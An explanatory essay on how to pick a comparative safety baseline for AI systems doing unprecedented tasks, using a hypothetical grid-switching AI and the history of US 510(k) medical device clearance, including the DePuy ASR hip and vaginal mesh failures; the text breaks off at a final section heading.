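# Choosing a safety baseline for AI doing tasks with no human or technical precedent

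## Comparative safety tests and unprecedented tasks

A comparative safety test judges a new product or machine by comparing its risk with that of something that already exists. In the United States, makers of many medical devices need only show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites a principle in European transport regulation as another established use of this idea. The principle is known by its French initials, GAMAB, meaning "globally at least as good". Some AI developers now reason this way when they decide how heavily to protect a new model. All these tests need a comparator, but an AI system may perform a task that no person or earlier machine has performed, in which case there is no record of how safely the task goes.

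Under a comparative criterion, a regulator accepts a system if it is at least as safe as, or not much riskier than, a stated baseline, which may be a person, a device, an AI model or a state of the world. If the criterion is absolute, the regulator accepts a system if its risk is below a fixed limit, regardless of what else exists. In *Acceptable Risk*, the risk researcher Fischhoff described that limit as perhaps the number that people who manage dangerous technologies seek most. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" that limits the risk each component of a system may contribute.

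### Why regulators compare

Comparative tests are attractive in practice because relative risk is often easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and leave little data, so their probability is hard to estimate, but Williams and colleagues point out that a comparison can still be informative when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. Suppose a laboratory test misses half of all dangerous faults. It understates the risk of both the old system and the new one, but it still ranks them correctly if it misses the same share of faults in each. That condition is easy to meet only when the two systems are similar.

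Comparison also helps when nobody knows the right answer. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) discusses an organisation that has two people score every application and wants to replace one of them with a language model. Nobody can say which of the old scores were correct, because the truth may be unknowable, emerge only years later, cost too much to establish, or depend on records the organisation prefers not to collect. Evaluators can still run both arrangements on the same applications and compare where the results differ and how stable each arrangement's results are.

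The other attraction of a comparative test is that somebody has already accepted the comparator's risk, so the regulator doesn't have to argue about how much risk is tolerable. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls this approach of searching for historical precedents to guide later decisions "bootstrapping".

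How much that acceptance is worth depends on how it came about. Chen and colleagues observe that people usually judge an existing process acceptable because it has not yet failed badly or because there is no better alternative, and that they rarely quantify its risks. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many of the human and automated systems that serve as baselines for AI never went through formal certification. Fischhoff and colleagues argue that a decision about acceptable risk is a choice between alternatives, so no single number can express what a society accepts. People who once tolerated a risk accepted it together with its benefits, when the other options looked worse. A new system with different benefits is therefore not acceptable merely because it matches that risk. The same argument counts against an absolute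 limit borrowed from another industry, so it gives no reason to prefer either kind of criterion.

### What a new system can be compared with

Anyone applying a comparative criterion must choose among at least six possible baselines. Human performance is the obvious choice for tasks people already do, but it is often less reliable than it seems. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers must measure human performance more rigorously and report it more openly before comparisons between people and models mean much.

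Existing technology is another possible baseline. When US nuclear regulators set safety goals in 1983, they compared nuclear power with coal, its competitor in generating electricity. For an AI model that anyone can download, the existing technology is the set of tools and closed models that people can already use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this baseline and adds that most current evaluations still do not use it systematically.

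A developer can also compare a system with an earlier version of it, for which the developer has test results, or with a competitor's system, for which it usually has none. A competitor is a strange baseline by the standards of other industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures by arguing that a rival had killed more people.

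The two remaining candidates are states of the world. One is the world at a fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline with only 2023-level technology and one that includes the most dangerous AI models already available. A model may add a great deal of risk relative to the 2023 baseline but almost none relative to the later one. The other candidate is the world in which the new system stays switched off. Doing nothing is seldom free of risk, since patients go untreated and old equipment keeps ageing.

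AI developers have not agreed on a shared safety baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models as baselines now in use.

### Three degrees of precedent

How much any baseline can tell a regulator depends on how close somebody has already come to doing the task.

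People already do some tasks that machines have not yet done. Driving was one before self-driving cars, and crash records covering enormous distances provided a human baseline. For such tasks, evaluators lack evidence of how the machine fails. A fault in shared software can appear in every copy on the same day, unlike a tired driver's mistake on one road. A trial can supply much of the missing evidence, because evaluators know which harms to count and can count them the same way for people and machines.

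In other cases, machines already do a slower or smaller version of the task, or the same task in a different setting. These machines have a safety record, but nobody has evidence about how the change in speed, scale or setting affects safety. The record applies to the new task only if that change leaves the causes of harm the same, and more data on the existing machines cannot confirm that it does. Even an unchanged model may pose a different risk in a new setting because, as *CENTRY* stresses, the risk may shift with the data, the computing resources and the conditions of deployment.

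For tasks that nobody does, the regulator lacks both an accident record and what people learn from accidents, such as how the task goes wrong and which warning signs matter. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts quantifying a scenario by estimating the risk without AI, and relies heavily on historical frequencies and incident reports to do so. It notes that no such baseline exists for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Component tests, simulations and expert judgement are still available, but Koessler and colleagues rate modelling and judgement as less reliable than data from past incidents.

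### An invented example: switching a national grid every second

One hypothetical example is an AI system that re-switches a whole national electricity grid every second. Operators can already change the route that power takes by opening and closing circuit breakers, which connect or disconnect lines. They can relieve an overloaded line this way without paying a power station to change its output. Each time, the AI would read the state of the entire network, choose a new pattern of connections and put it into effect. No control room or existing controller works so fast over so wide an area.

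Similar but slower tasks already exist. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that operators of local distribution networks typically wait several days, and often weeks or months, between rearrangements of their networks. On the high-voltage network, a tool called GridOptions already helps control-room operators choose switching actions a day ahead. Fully autonomous switching is still at the research stage. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained AI agents for it and found that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, was not enough without rules of thumb from power engineering.

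The survey gives a reason to resist if a developer therefore presents the invented system as a faster version of something familiar. Every switching action disturbs the grid, and a sequence of them can pass through an unsafe arrangement even when the first and last arrangements are both safe. Switching on high-voltage networks has usually left stability unaffected because operators leave enough time between actions for the system to settle. In grids with many wind, solar and battery units, the disturbances that matter can last from milliseconds to tens of seconds, so a controller that acts every second could be acting before the effects of its last ten or twenty actions have settled. It would lack the pause on which the good record of slow switching depends.

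Wear on the equipment is as unfamiliar as the dynamics. Breakers often withstand tens of thousands of operations, but one that lasts for 50,000 would wear out in about fourteen hours if it operated every second, so the AI would have to spread its actions across different breakers. Engineers also can't test every arrangement in advance. A standard test network with only 14 nodes has about 390 billion possible arrangements, and testing one per second would take more than 12,000 years.

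Now suppose, generously, that analysts could put a number on the risk. Let one customer without power for one hour count as one customer-hour, and let the expected loss with the AI in charge be 10 million customer-hours a year from its planned launch in ten years' time. All figures here are invented. Three baselines are easy to defend:

| Baseline | Expected loss per year (million customer-hours) | Change with the AI | Verdict under "at least as safe" |
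|---|---|---|---|
| Today's grid with today's operators | 8 | +2 | Reject |
| The grid in ten years, with advisory switching software in every control room | 10 | 0 | Accept, with nothing to spare |
| The grid in ten years, with no new tools | 14 | −4 | Accept as a clear improvement |

The system is the same in every row. Today's grid is the natural baseline for someone who wants the public to be no worse off than it is now. The grid with no new tools isolates the effect of switching on the AI, but it also credits the AI with every improvement that a cheaper measure could have made. If the decision is a choice between alternatives, as Fischhoff and colleagues hold, the advisory software belongs in the comparison, and the AI's large advantage disappears. They found that how people define the problem, including which options they consider, is the controlling factor in many decisions about acceptable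 risk, so a developer that picks its own baseline has a good deal of control over the verdict.

The figure of 10 million is the least certain number in the table. Suppose it consists of 1 million customer-hours from ordinary outages and 9 million from a 1% yearly chance of a nationwide collapse that leaves 30 million customers without power for 30 hours. Today's operators lose 7.1 million to ordinary outages and 0.9 million to a collapse that comes once in a thousand years. A ten-year trial of the AI would have a 90% chance of including no collapse. The AI would then appear to cause about one-seventh of the operators' losses, even though its expected losses are higher. Ruling out a 1% yearly chance of collapse with the usual 95% confidence would take roughly 300 years without one.

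### Percentages and absolute increases

Comparisons often express a change in risk as a percentage, which doesn't show how large the baseline risk is. Koessler and colleagues point out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. In a country with 100,000 fatal heart attacks and one fatal shark attack a year (round numbers, for illustration), the first increase means 5,000 more deaths every year and the second means one more death every twenty years. They therefore recommend that limits on added risk state the increase in absolute terms, even where the criterion is comparative. Calculating the absolute increase means multiplying the relative increase by the baseline risk, so relative measurement loses some of its convenience because the baseline must be estimated.

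Converting risks to customer-hours matters even more when a system lowers one risk and raises another. Compared with today's operators, the hypothetical AI cuts losses from ordinary outages by 86% but makes a nationwide collapse ten times as likely. Those two figures can't be added together until both are converted to customer-hours. Each year, customers would then lose 6.1 million fewer hours to ordinary outages and 8.1 million more to collapses, for a net loss of 2 million customer-hours.

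Percentages cannot express the increase in an entirely new risk, because the baseline is zero. For example, no blackout today happens because a controller reacted, second by second, to disturbances from its own earlier switching. The absolute increase in that risk equals the whole of the new risk, so subtracting the baseline changes nothing. A regulator who wants to accept the system as "not much riskier" than the baseline must therefore set an absolute limit on the customer-hours of lost power, or the deaths, that count as "not much".

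## The equivalence test for US medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows companies to sell most moderate-risk medical devices in the US once the agency finds them substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. This permission is called 510(k) clearance, after the section of the law under which companies notify the agency. If a new device raises a safety question that the predicate did not, the predicate cannot serve as the baseline and the company must take another route. Congress set up this system in 1976, with the devices then on sale as the first baseline.

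### Devices already on sale in 1976

Until 1976, the FDA had little power to examine a device before it reached patients. Congress acted after a run of injuries, the best known from the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious pelvic infections. The Medical Device Amendments became law on 28 May 1976 and required the FDA to sort every type of device then on the market into three classes. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes these as low, moderate and high risk. Class III, the high-risk class, typically requires premarket approval (PMA), for which a company must show directly that its device is reasonably safe and effective.

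Any device introduced after that date is in Class III by default. The Supreme Court explained in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that Congress let existing devices stay on the market because hospitals could not give them up while the FDA reviewed them. But the makers of those devices would then have had the market to themselves while newcomers waited for approval, and improvements would have reached patients slowly. Congress therefore let a newcomer skip premarket approval if its device was substantially equivalent to an old one, an exception meant at least as much to keep competition fair as to keep patients safe.

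The FDA disputes that the old devices were an unexamined baseline. In its guidance *The 510(k) Program* (2014), it explains that it relies partly on its earlier finding of reasonable assurance that the predicate is safe and effective. For a device from before 1976, however, that finding concerns the type of device. The agency decided that a certain level of control would be enough for devices of that general design and purpose, without requiring any maker to show that its particular model was safe.

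Sorting the old devices has also taken decades. Makers of some high-risk types could keep using 510(k) clearance until the FDA ordered them to seek premarket approval, and until 2012 each such order required a full regulation. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) cites a government count of 342 submissions for Class III devices that went through the 510(k) process between 2003 and 2007, of which the FDA cleared 228. Some types from before 1976 still have no class. In June 2026, the FDA added five of these unclassified types to a list of low-risk devices that no longer need clearance, according to 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital equipment staff.

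### How the FDA decides

The FDA developed its method of judging equivalence in practice and set it out in a 1986 memorandum. Congress wrote it into law in 1990. A company must notify the agency at least 90 days before it starts selling a device, and reviewers then work through a fixed series of questions. The last column of the table follows a hypothetical example from the FDA's guidance, a knee implant with a new coating called X.

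| Step | What the FDA asks | What the answer leads to | The knee implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the predicate legally marketed? | No: not equivalent | Yes, a knee implant with coating A |
| 2 | Do both devices have the same intended use? | No: not equivalent | Yes |
| 3 | Do they have the same technological characteristics? | Yes: equivalent | No, the coatings differ chemically |
| 4 | Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? | Yes: not equivalent | No |
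| 5a | Are the methods for testing the differences acceptable? | No: not equivalent | Yes |
| 5b | Do the data show equivalence? | Yes: equivalent. No: not equivalent | Left open |

Three kinds of device can serve as a predicate: one sold before 28 May 1976 that doesn't need premarket approval, one that the FDA has moved from Class III to a lower class, and one that the FDA has found substantially equivalent to another device. Each newly cleared device can therefore be a predicate for a later one.

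A device's intended use is its general purpose. Its "indications for use" are narrower and name the disease and the patients. A company may change the indications and keep the same intended use, as long as the predicate can still substitute for an independent assessment. The FDA illustrates the limit with a surgical device cleared for destroying heart tissue, whose maker wants to offer it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The device affects tissue in the same way as before, but the treatment needs long scars in a maze-like pattern, which raise the risk of blocking the heart's own signals. Only a clinical study can show whether patients get better. The agency treats this as a new intended use and requires premarket approval. About a tenth of its "not substantially equivalent" findings are based on a new intended use.

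Technological characteristics count as different if there is a significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features. Such changes are common, since companies rarely submit a device identical to its predicate. The hardest judgement in the process is whether a change raises a "different question", meaning one that did not apply to the predicate and that poses a significant concern for the new device. The FDA's clearest example is a tool for dissecting embryos. If the predicate cuts mechanically and the new tool uses a laser, reviewers have to ask how the heat affects the embryo. The new tool is not equivalent because that question did not apply to the mechanical one.

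The result depends heavily on how broadly the reviewer words the question. For the knee implant, the FDA asks whether the coating is biocompatible and whether it affects how the implant stays fixed in the bone. Those questions apply to every coating, so coating X passes. If the agency had asked whether the particular compounds in coating X are toxic, that question would never have arisen for coating A. The laser could have passed if the agency had asked whether the tool harms the embryo. Both of the FDA's answers are sensible, but they come from knowing how implants and embryo tools do harm, not from the wording of the statute.

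Reviewers of an unprecedented task lack much of that knowledge. For the invented AI system that re-switches a national grid every second, a narrowly worded question would be whether each action disturbs the grid before the effects of the last one have settled. That question never arose for operators who waited between actions. A broadly worded question would be whether switching can make the grid unstable. This applies to slow switching too, so the system would go on to the next step. The FDA rarely rejects a device at this step, although companies commonly submit devices that differ technologically from their predicates.

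### What evidence is enough

Once the agency decides that the old questions still apply, the statute requires the new device to be "as safe and effective" as a legally marketed one. Effectiveness matters because the law weighs a device's probable benefits against its probable risks. The FDA has separate guidance on comparing a new device's benefits and risks with those of a predicate. This kind of equivalence test is therefore less open to Fischhoff and colleagues' objection that people accept a risk only together with its benefits, at least when the new device offers much the same benefits as the old one.

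The law also requires the FDA to ask for no more than the minimum information it needs. The agency starts with descriptions of the materials and design, which are seldom enough alone, then moves on to laboratory tests of properties such as strength, sterility and software performance. If those tests are not enough, it asks for animal or biocompatibility studies. Studies in patients come last, and in 2014 the FDA's main device office asked for clinical data in fewer than 10% of submissions. It requests them, for example, when a laboratory cannot reproduce how people will use the device or how similar devices have failed. Known failures therefore help determine what the agency asks for. This is a sound principle for infusion pumps and catheters, but it gives less guidance when nothing similar has failed yet.

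More limited testing may be enough for types of device with a long history of safe use and a mechanism that engineers understand well. If a type of device causes a pattern of injuries, the FDA may require more evidence from everyone who makes it. The baseline for evidence can therefore rise even though the legal test stays the same.

### After a finding of "not substantially equivalent"

If the only problem was weak data, the company can submit again with better data. A device goes automatically into Class III if it has no suitable predicate, has a new intended use or raises different safety questions, however small its actual risk. Its maker must then seek premarket approval or, if the device has low or moderate risk, De Novo classification, which was created for devices with no predicate. Since 2012 companies have been able to apply for De Novo classification directly, without first being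 rejected. Devices that treat small numbers of patients can also take a humanitarian route, which requires probable benefit instead of proof of effectiveness.

By default, a device with no comparator gets more scrutiny. The company must show that the risk is low to get lighter treatment, and the FDA does not have to prove that the risk is high. This gives companies a strong incentive to find a predicate. In the government count that Kramer and colleagues cite, the FDA cleared 90% of 13,199 submissions for Class I and II devices between 2003 and 2007. Premarket approval is slower. Among applications that went before advisory committees in roughly the same years, reviews took an average of 513 days, and applicants filed an average of 13 amendments each.

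### Combining predicates

A company may cite several predicates. The FDA gives the example of a dialysis catheter whose external part resembles one earlier catheter and whose tip resembles another. The company can rely on both predicates because they have the same intended use as the new catheter. It can't use one device to establish the intended use and a device with a different use to establish the technology. The agency calls that a "split predicate" and rejects it, because it would allow a company to claim equivalence for almost any device by combining unrelated predicates.

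The rule allows some new combinations of existing functions. A patient monitor may combine several measurements, each with its own predicate, but the FDA accepts the combination only on the assumption that the measurements don't interfere with each other. If an added feature brings new risks that make a comparison impossible, the device no longer qualifies.

A reference device has a smaller role. Suppose no knee implant has ever had coating X but a hip implant has. The hip implant cannot be the predicate, because it belongs in a different joint. But once the knee implant has passed the question about different safety concerns, the hip implant can show which tests of strength, abrasion and biocompatibility suit the coating. The company must still run those tests on its own device. If the same coating had appeared only on a heart implant, the tests might not carry over.

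### A legal predicate can have a poor safety record

The law disqualifies an otherwise valid predicate only if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it misbranded or adulterated. Most recalls are voluntary decisions by the company, which do not by themselves disqualify a device. In its draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), the FDA distinguishes between a valid predicate, which meets the legal conditions, and one that is a good choice.

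There is also no age limit on predicates. FDAnews reported in *FDA Unveils Safety and Performance 510(k) Pathway*, around the start of 2019, that almost 20% of clearances at the time relied on predicates more than ten years old. A predicate's age alone may do no harm, and a long record is useful. A legal predicate with a bad record is more troubling, because a new device can pass by matching it. Certain hip implants and vaginal meshes made this weakness notorious.

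### *Medtronic v. Lohr* and a real clearance

The case that reached the Supreme Court in 1996 began with an ordinary clearance. In 1982 Medtronic notified the FDA that it intended to sell the Model 4011, a pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the electrical pulse to the heart. The FDA found the lead substantially equivalent to devices on sale before the 1976 law and allowed Medtronic to sell it subject only to the general controls that apply to all devices. The agency added that it was not endorsing the lead's safety.

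Lora Lohr received a pacemaker with one of these leads in 1987. The pacemaker failed at the end of 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. When she sued under Florida law, Medtronic argued that federal regulation of the device overrode her claims. All nine justices agreed that she could pursue her claim of defective design, and a majority let the rest of her suit proceed.

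The Court's reasoning depended on what the clearance had established. It adopted the lower court's description of the process as "focused on equivalence, not safety". Nobody had formally reviewed the Model 4011, or the older devices the FDA had compared it with, for safety or effectiveness under the 1976 law. The justices also noted that a premarket approval took about 1,200 hours, while a 510(k) review took an average of 20. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Court reached the opposite result for a device with premarket approval, because the FDA had reviewed that device for safety.

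*Lohr* is weaker evidence about current practice than its most quoted phrase suggests. The FDA cleared the lead eight years before Congress added "as safe and effective" to the definition of equivalence, and the agency maintains that safety and effectiveness now underlie every 510(k) decision. But the Court's point about the baseline still holds. A finding that a new lead is as safe as an old one shows how safe the new lead is only if the old lead's safety is known.

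### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, to examine the 510(k) process. The institute's committee published its report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, in 2011. It concluded that 510(k) clearance generally does not establish that a device is safe and effective, and that adjusting the process could not fix this, because the law requires a comparison with devices whose own safety nobody had systematically assessed. The committee did not conclude that devices on the market were generally unsafe, only that clearance could not show whether they were. It recommended replacing the process with a new system that includes checks before and after sale.

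Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, replied that the agency did not believe the process should be abolished but was open to proposals for improving it. AdvaMed, the main industry association, said the report didn't deserve serious consideration from Congress or the administration. It objected that the committee wanted to discard a working system for one that nobody had specified or tried.

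The industry had a fair point about the missing alternative. A working system can have a good overall record even if its legal test does not measure safety directly, because engineers, standards and surgeons also keep devices safe. But a good record doesn't answer the committee's argument, which was about what a clearance proves. A new field that copied the test would get the comparison without the decades of engineering practice that surround it. Congress changed parts of the device law in 2012 but kept substantial equivalence.

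### The performance-based route of 2019

The FDA's later reforms worked within the existing statute. In its final guidance *Safety and Performance Based Pathway* (2019), the FDA lets makers of certain well-understood devices show that a device meets performance criteria the agency has published for its type, instead of testing it against a predicate. Healthcare Purchasing News reported in *FDA Safety and Performance Based Pathway performance criteria* (2019) that the first eligible devices included Foley catheters and skin electrodes for recording. The FDA added dental implants in October 2024.

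The route is only partly an absolute criterion, because a company must still name a predicate to show that the intended use is the same and that the technology raises no different questions. The device must then meet all the published criteria, which replace the direct comparison of performance. The FDA bases these criteria on devices already on sale and commits to matching the performance of one or more of them, so a device can pass without being as good as the best available.

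One advantage of a fixed pass mark over a fresh comparison each time is that it changes only if the FDA changes it. If a device passes narrowly, the next applicant must still meet the same mark and cannot cite that device to claim a lower one. But the agency can write such criteria only because it has data on many similar devices and knows which measurements matter. It has neither the data nor that knowledge for a device that does something unprecedented, and such a device could not get past the earlier steps anyway. At the end of 2026, the route remains voluntary and open to the listed device types, and the FDA classes the guidance behind it as final.

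### The 2023 draft on choosing predicates

In November 2018 the FDA said it wanted companies to rely on more modern predicates. It considered publishing a list of devices cleared by comparison with predicates more than ten years old, and asked for comments in January 2019. It changed its mind after reading the comments, because a predicate's age is a poor measure of safety. An old implant may have years of evidence about how it lasts inside the body, which a new one can't have, while a recent software predicate is more likely to have modern protection against hacking.

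In its draft guidance of September 2023, the FDA therefore recommends that companies consider a predicate's record when choosing one. They should prefer a predicate that its maker tested with well-established methods and that continues to perform as expected in use. They should avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems in their use or design, or with a design-related recall. To check, a company would search the FDA's public databases of injuries, malfunctions and recalls. If it found, for instance, that an infusion pump's batteries often failed and caused serious injuries, it should look for a different predicate.

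These recommendations are not binding. If every valid predicate has a problem, the company may still use one and explain how its own device deals with the problem. This can be reasonable, since a pump with a better battery improves on its predicate. The agency also wants companies to describe their choice in the public summary of each clearance, so that outsiders can see when a device was compared with a flawed predicate. Even a final version of the guidance would leave such predicates legal, because guidance cannot change the statute.

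The guidance appears not to have been finalized by the end of 2026. In *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the FDA put it on an "Under Construction" list with two related documents, one on clinical data in 510(k) submissions and one on evidence for implants. The list is for documents that the FDA will develop as resources permit and that are on neither of its priority lists. The agency published its plans for the next fiscal year on 1 October 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the top priorities included AI-enabled devices and robotic surgery.

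## Hip implants and vaginal mesh

Metal-on-metal hip implants and vaginal mesh are probably the best-known failures among devices that reached patients through 510(k) clearance. Researchers have used the FDA's public files to trace the chain of predicate devices behind each, so we can find where equivalence to a predicate stopped giving useful information about safety.

### The ancestry of the DePuy ASR hip

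An artificial hip has a metal or ceramic ball on top of a stem in the thigh bone, and the ball turns inside a cup fixed to the pelvis. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, made both the ball and the cup of its ASR XL hip from a cobalt-chrome alloy. The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. The hip was in Class III, the high-risk category, but it belonged to one of the older device types whose makers could still use the 510(k) process.

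Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the implant's predicates back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 cups and 15 femoral heads and sleeves, the adapters that join a head to a stem. The chain ended at the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash, three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), which quotes the same article, all three had gone out of use long before 2008. Patients who had them were much more likely than other hip patients to need another operation to repair or replace the implant.

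None of this history appears in DePuy's submission, because a company has to name only its immediate predicates. The file, *K080991 · DePuy Orthopaedics, Inc.* on the site of Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA records, lists seven predicates and describes the ASR XL as a line extension. DePuy wanted to add cups of 64 to 70 mm and heads of 57 to 63 mm to a range whose largest head was 55 mm. It argued that the design, materials and intended use resembled those of the predicates and that the larger sizes raised no new safety issues. The FDA received the submission on 7 April and cleared the hip less than three months later.

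Ardaugh and colleagues object that the hip's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large head each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had all three. They call this a "split predicate". The FDA's ban on split predicates is narrower and did not apply, because DePuy's predicates were all parts for hip surgery. The combination may also be older than the ASR XL, since DePuy's main predicate, an ASR system that the FDA cleared in 2005, already paired one-piece metal cups with heads of 39 to 55 mm.

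A predicate's record shows how a feature performed with that predicate's other parts, and the parts of a hip affect each other. The head and cup rub together, and *Framing the failure of medical implants* describes how wear between the ASR's two metal surfaces released tiny particles into patients' blood. High levels of cobalt and chromium are associated with inflammation around the joint, and some hips were failing before the patient felt pain.

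Head size is one plausible cause of failure. RAPS reported that a study in *The Lancet* found the failure rate of metal-on-metal hips with stems rose by 2% for each extra millimetre of head diameter. If that held at the largest sizes, going from a 55 mm head to a 63 mm head would raise the failure rate by about 17%. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) advises doctors to consider extra tests for patients whose cup sits at a steep angle, particularly if they have a small component.

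The hypothetical grid-switching AI would present the same difficulty. Its developer might build it from a forecasting model, a planning program and automatic breakers, all with good records. Those records would not show what happens when the planner reacts to a forecast that its own last action has made wrong.

### How often the ASR failed

In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that surgeons had revised about 13% of these hips within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. Patients with five years of follow-up by 2010 must have received their implants well before the US clearance. According to *Framing the failure of medical implants*, the first reports of high revision rates for the ASR came from the Australian registry in 2007. Some of the warning evidence therefore existed before the ASR XL was cleared, but it was about patient outcomes,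 and DePuy's submission contained no clinical data.

DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. By then about 93,000 patients had received some type of ASR implant, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. The FDA's recall entry lists the device's design as the cause.

This chain failed in two ways. The failure of the three original hips never counted against the later hips based on them, so even a perfectly equivalent hip would have been only as good as ones that surgeons had abandoned. The new combination of features was the more serious problem, because it would have mattered even if the original hips had been excellent. A hip that matches one device's coating and another's head size may not last as long as either.

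Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have found the problem, since the Australian registry showed an excess of revisions after nine months. For a trial with 200 patients in each group, the five-year rates from England and Wales imply an expected 26 revisions with the ASR and about six with other hips. That difference is far easier to detect than a change in the chance of a rare catastrophe, although surgeons would have had to wait years for the full result. Moving such implants to premarket approval would not guarantee a trial like this, because premarket approval does not always involve a randomised trial. Redberg makes this point in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) and calls for both premarket approval and randomised trials.

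### From hernias to the vagina

Surgical mesh is a screen, usually of plastic, that surgeons implant to reinforce weak tissue. The FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh* (2011) dates the use of mesh in abdominal hernias to the 1950s. In the 1990s gynaecologists began cutting hernia mesh to shape and inserting it through the vagina. They used it for stress urinary incontinence, in which urine leaks during physical activity, and for pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder bulge into the vagina. Manufacturers then developed products for each purpose, and the FDA cleared the first for incontinence in 1996 and the first for prolapse in 2002. Its reviewers mainly assessed mechanical performance and material safety, using laboratory or animal tests, and typically did not use clinical data.

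Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017), in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, found 61 devices whose clearance ultimately relied on two products. One was Mersilene, a polyester mesh that surgeons had used for hernias since 1954. The other was Boston Scientific's ProteGen sling, a support for the urethra that the FDA cleared in 1996. According to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, ProteGen's own clearance relied on Mersilene, which nobody had tested in the pelvic floor. In effect, the clearance of all 61 devices relied on one hernia mesh.

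Heneghan and colleagues found no clinical trial evidence in the submissions for any of the 61 devices. They could match 29 mesh products to both a clearance and a first published randomised trial. The trial always appeared after clearance, by a median of five years and in one case by 14 years.

Comparison with hernia mesh became much less useful when surgeons began placing mesh in the vagina. Decades of hernia repairs had shown how mesh behaves in the wall of the abdomen. In the vagina, it can wear through the surrounding tissue, a complication called erosion. The FDA's 2011 review cites 110 studies of 11,785 women, in which about 10% of those who had mesh inserted through the vagina for prolapse had an erosion within a year. When surgeons placed mesh for prolapse through the abdomen, the median rate was 4% within 23 months. For incontinence slings, the FDA puts the average at about 2% after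 one year. These figures come from different operations on different patients, so they don't isolate the effect of location, but they suggest that even a good record for slings was a poor guide to prolapse repair, although the two sites are only a few centimetres apart.

The equivalence test could have stopped the chain at the move from hernia to prolapse if the FDA had treated it as a new intended use or as raising a different safety question. But the FDA describes mesh as an implant for reinforcing weak soft tissue or bone, which covers both conditions. Nobody knew what to test, either. In its 1999 guidance, the FDA asked makers of new mesh for its tensile and burst strength but not for tests of repeated loading. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* notes that little was known at the time about the mechanics of the pelvic floor or what would make a mesh suitable for it.

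Surgeons were already putting hernia mesh in the vagina before any company asked the FDA to clear a product for that use. A stricter test for new devices would not have prevented the practice from starting, although it might have kept manufacturers from turning it into a large market.

### ProteGen's recall and its descendants

Boston Scientific had tested the material in its ProteGen sling in rats for 90 days, and the material was already used in blood-vessel grafts. In a 2010 article quoted in Drugwatch's *Transvaginal Mesh Recalls & Discontinued Products*, Wall and Brown described this evidence and called the sling's results "disastrous". The company recalled the sling in 1999 after more women than expected had erosions and reopened wounds.

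By then other slings had already used ProteGen as a predicate, including one the FDA cleared in 1997 and another in 1998. The recall didn't cancel their clearances, and companies could go on citing them as predicates. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traces the ancestors of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Its network includes ProteGen's clearance number, under the name "Surgical Fabrics", with 103 descendants. But its list of ancestors recalled for design or material flaws contains only three meshes, and ProteGen isn't one of them. If researchers looking for recalled ancestors left out one as notorious as ProteGen, a company choosing a predicate could easily overlook it too.

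News of failures also spread slowly compared with how quickly new devices appeared. In Zargar and Carr's sample, the immediate predicates had been on the market for an average of 4.5 years. Heneghan and colleagues found a median wait of five years for a first randomised trial. The two samples cover different sets of mesh, but together they suggest that a typical mesh could become a predicate before anyone had published a trial of it.

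Injury reports were a weak substitute. Industry figures in the FDA's 2011 review imply about 75,000 vaginal mesh operations for prolapse in 2010. At a 10% erosion rate, those operations would lead to about 7,500 erosions. In the three years from 2008 to 2010, the FDA received 1,503 reports of problems of any kind with prolapse mesh. The agency told doctors in 2008 that serious complications were rare, and withdrew that statement in 2011.

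### The FDA changes the baseline

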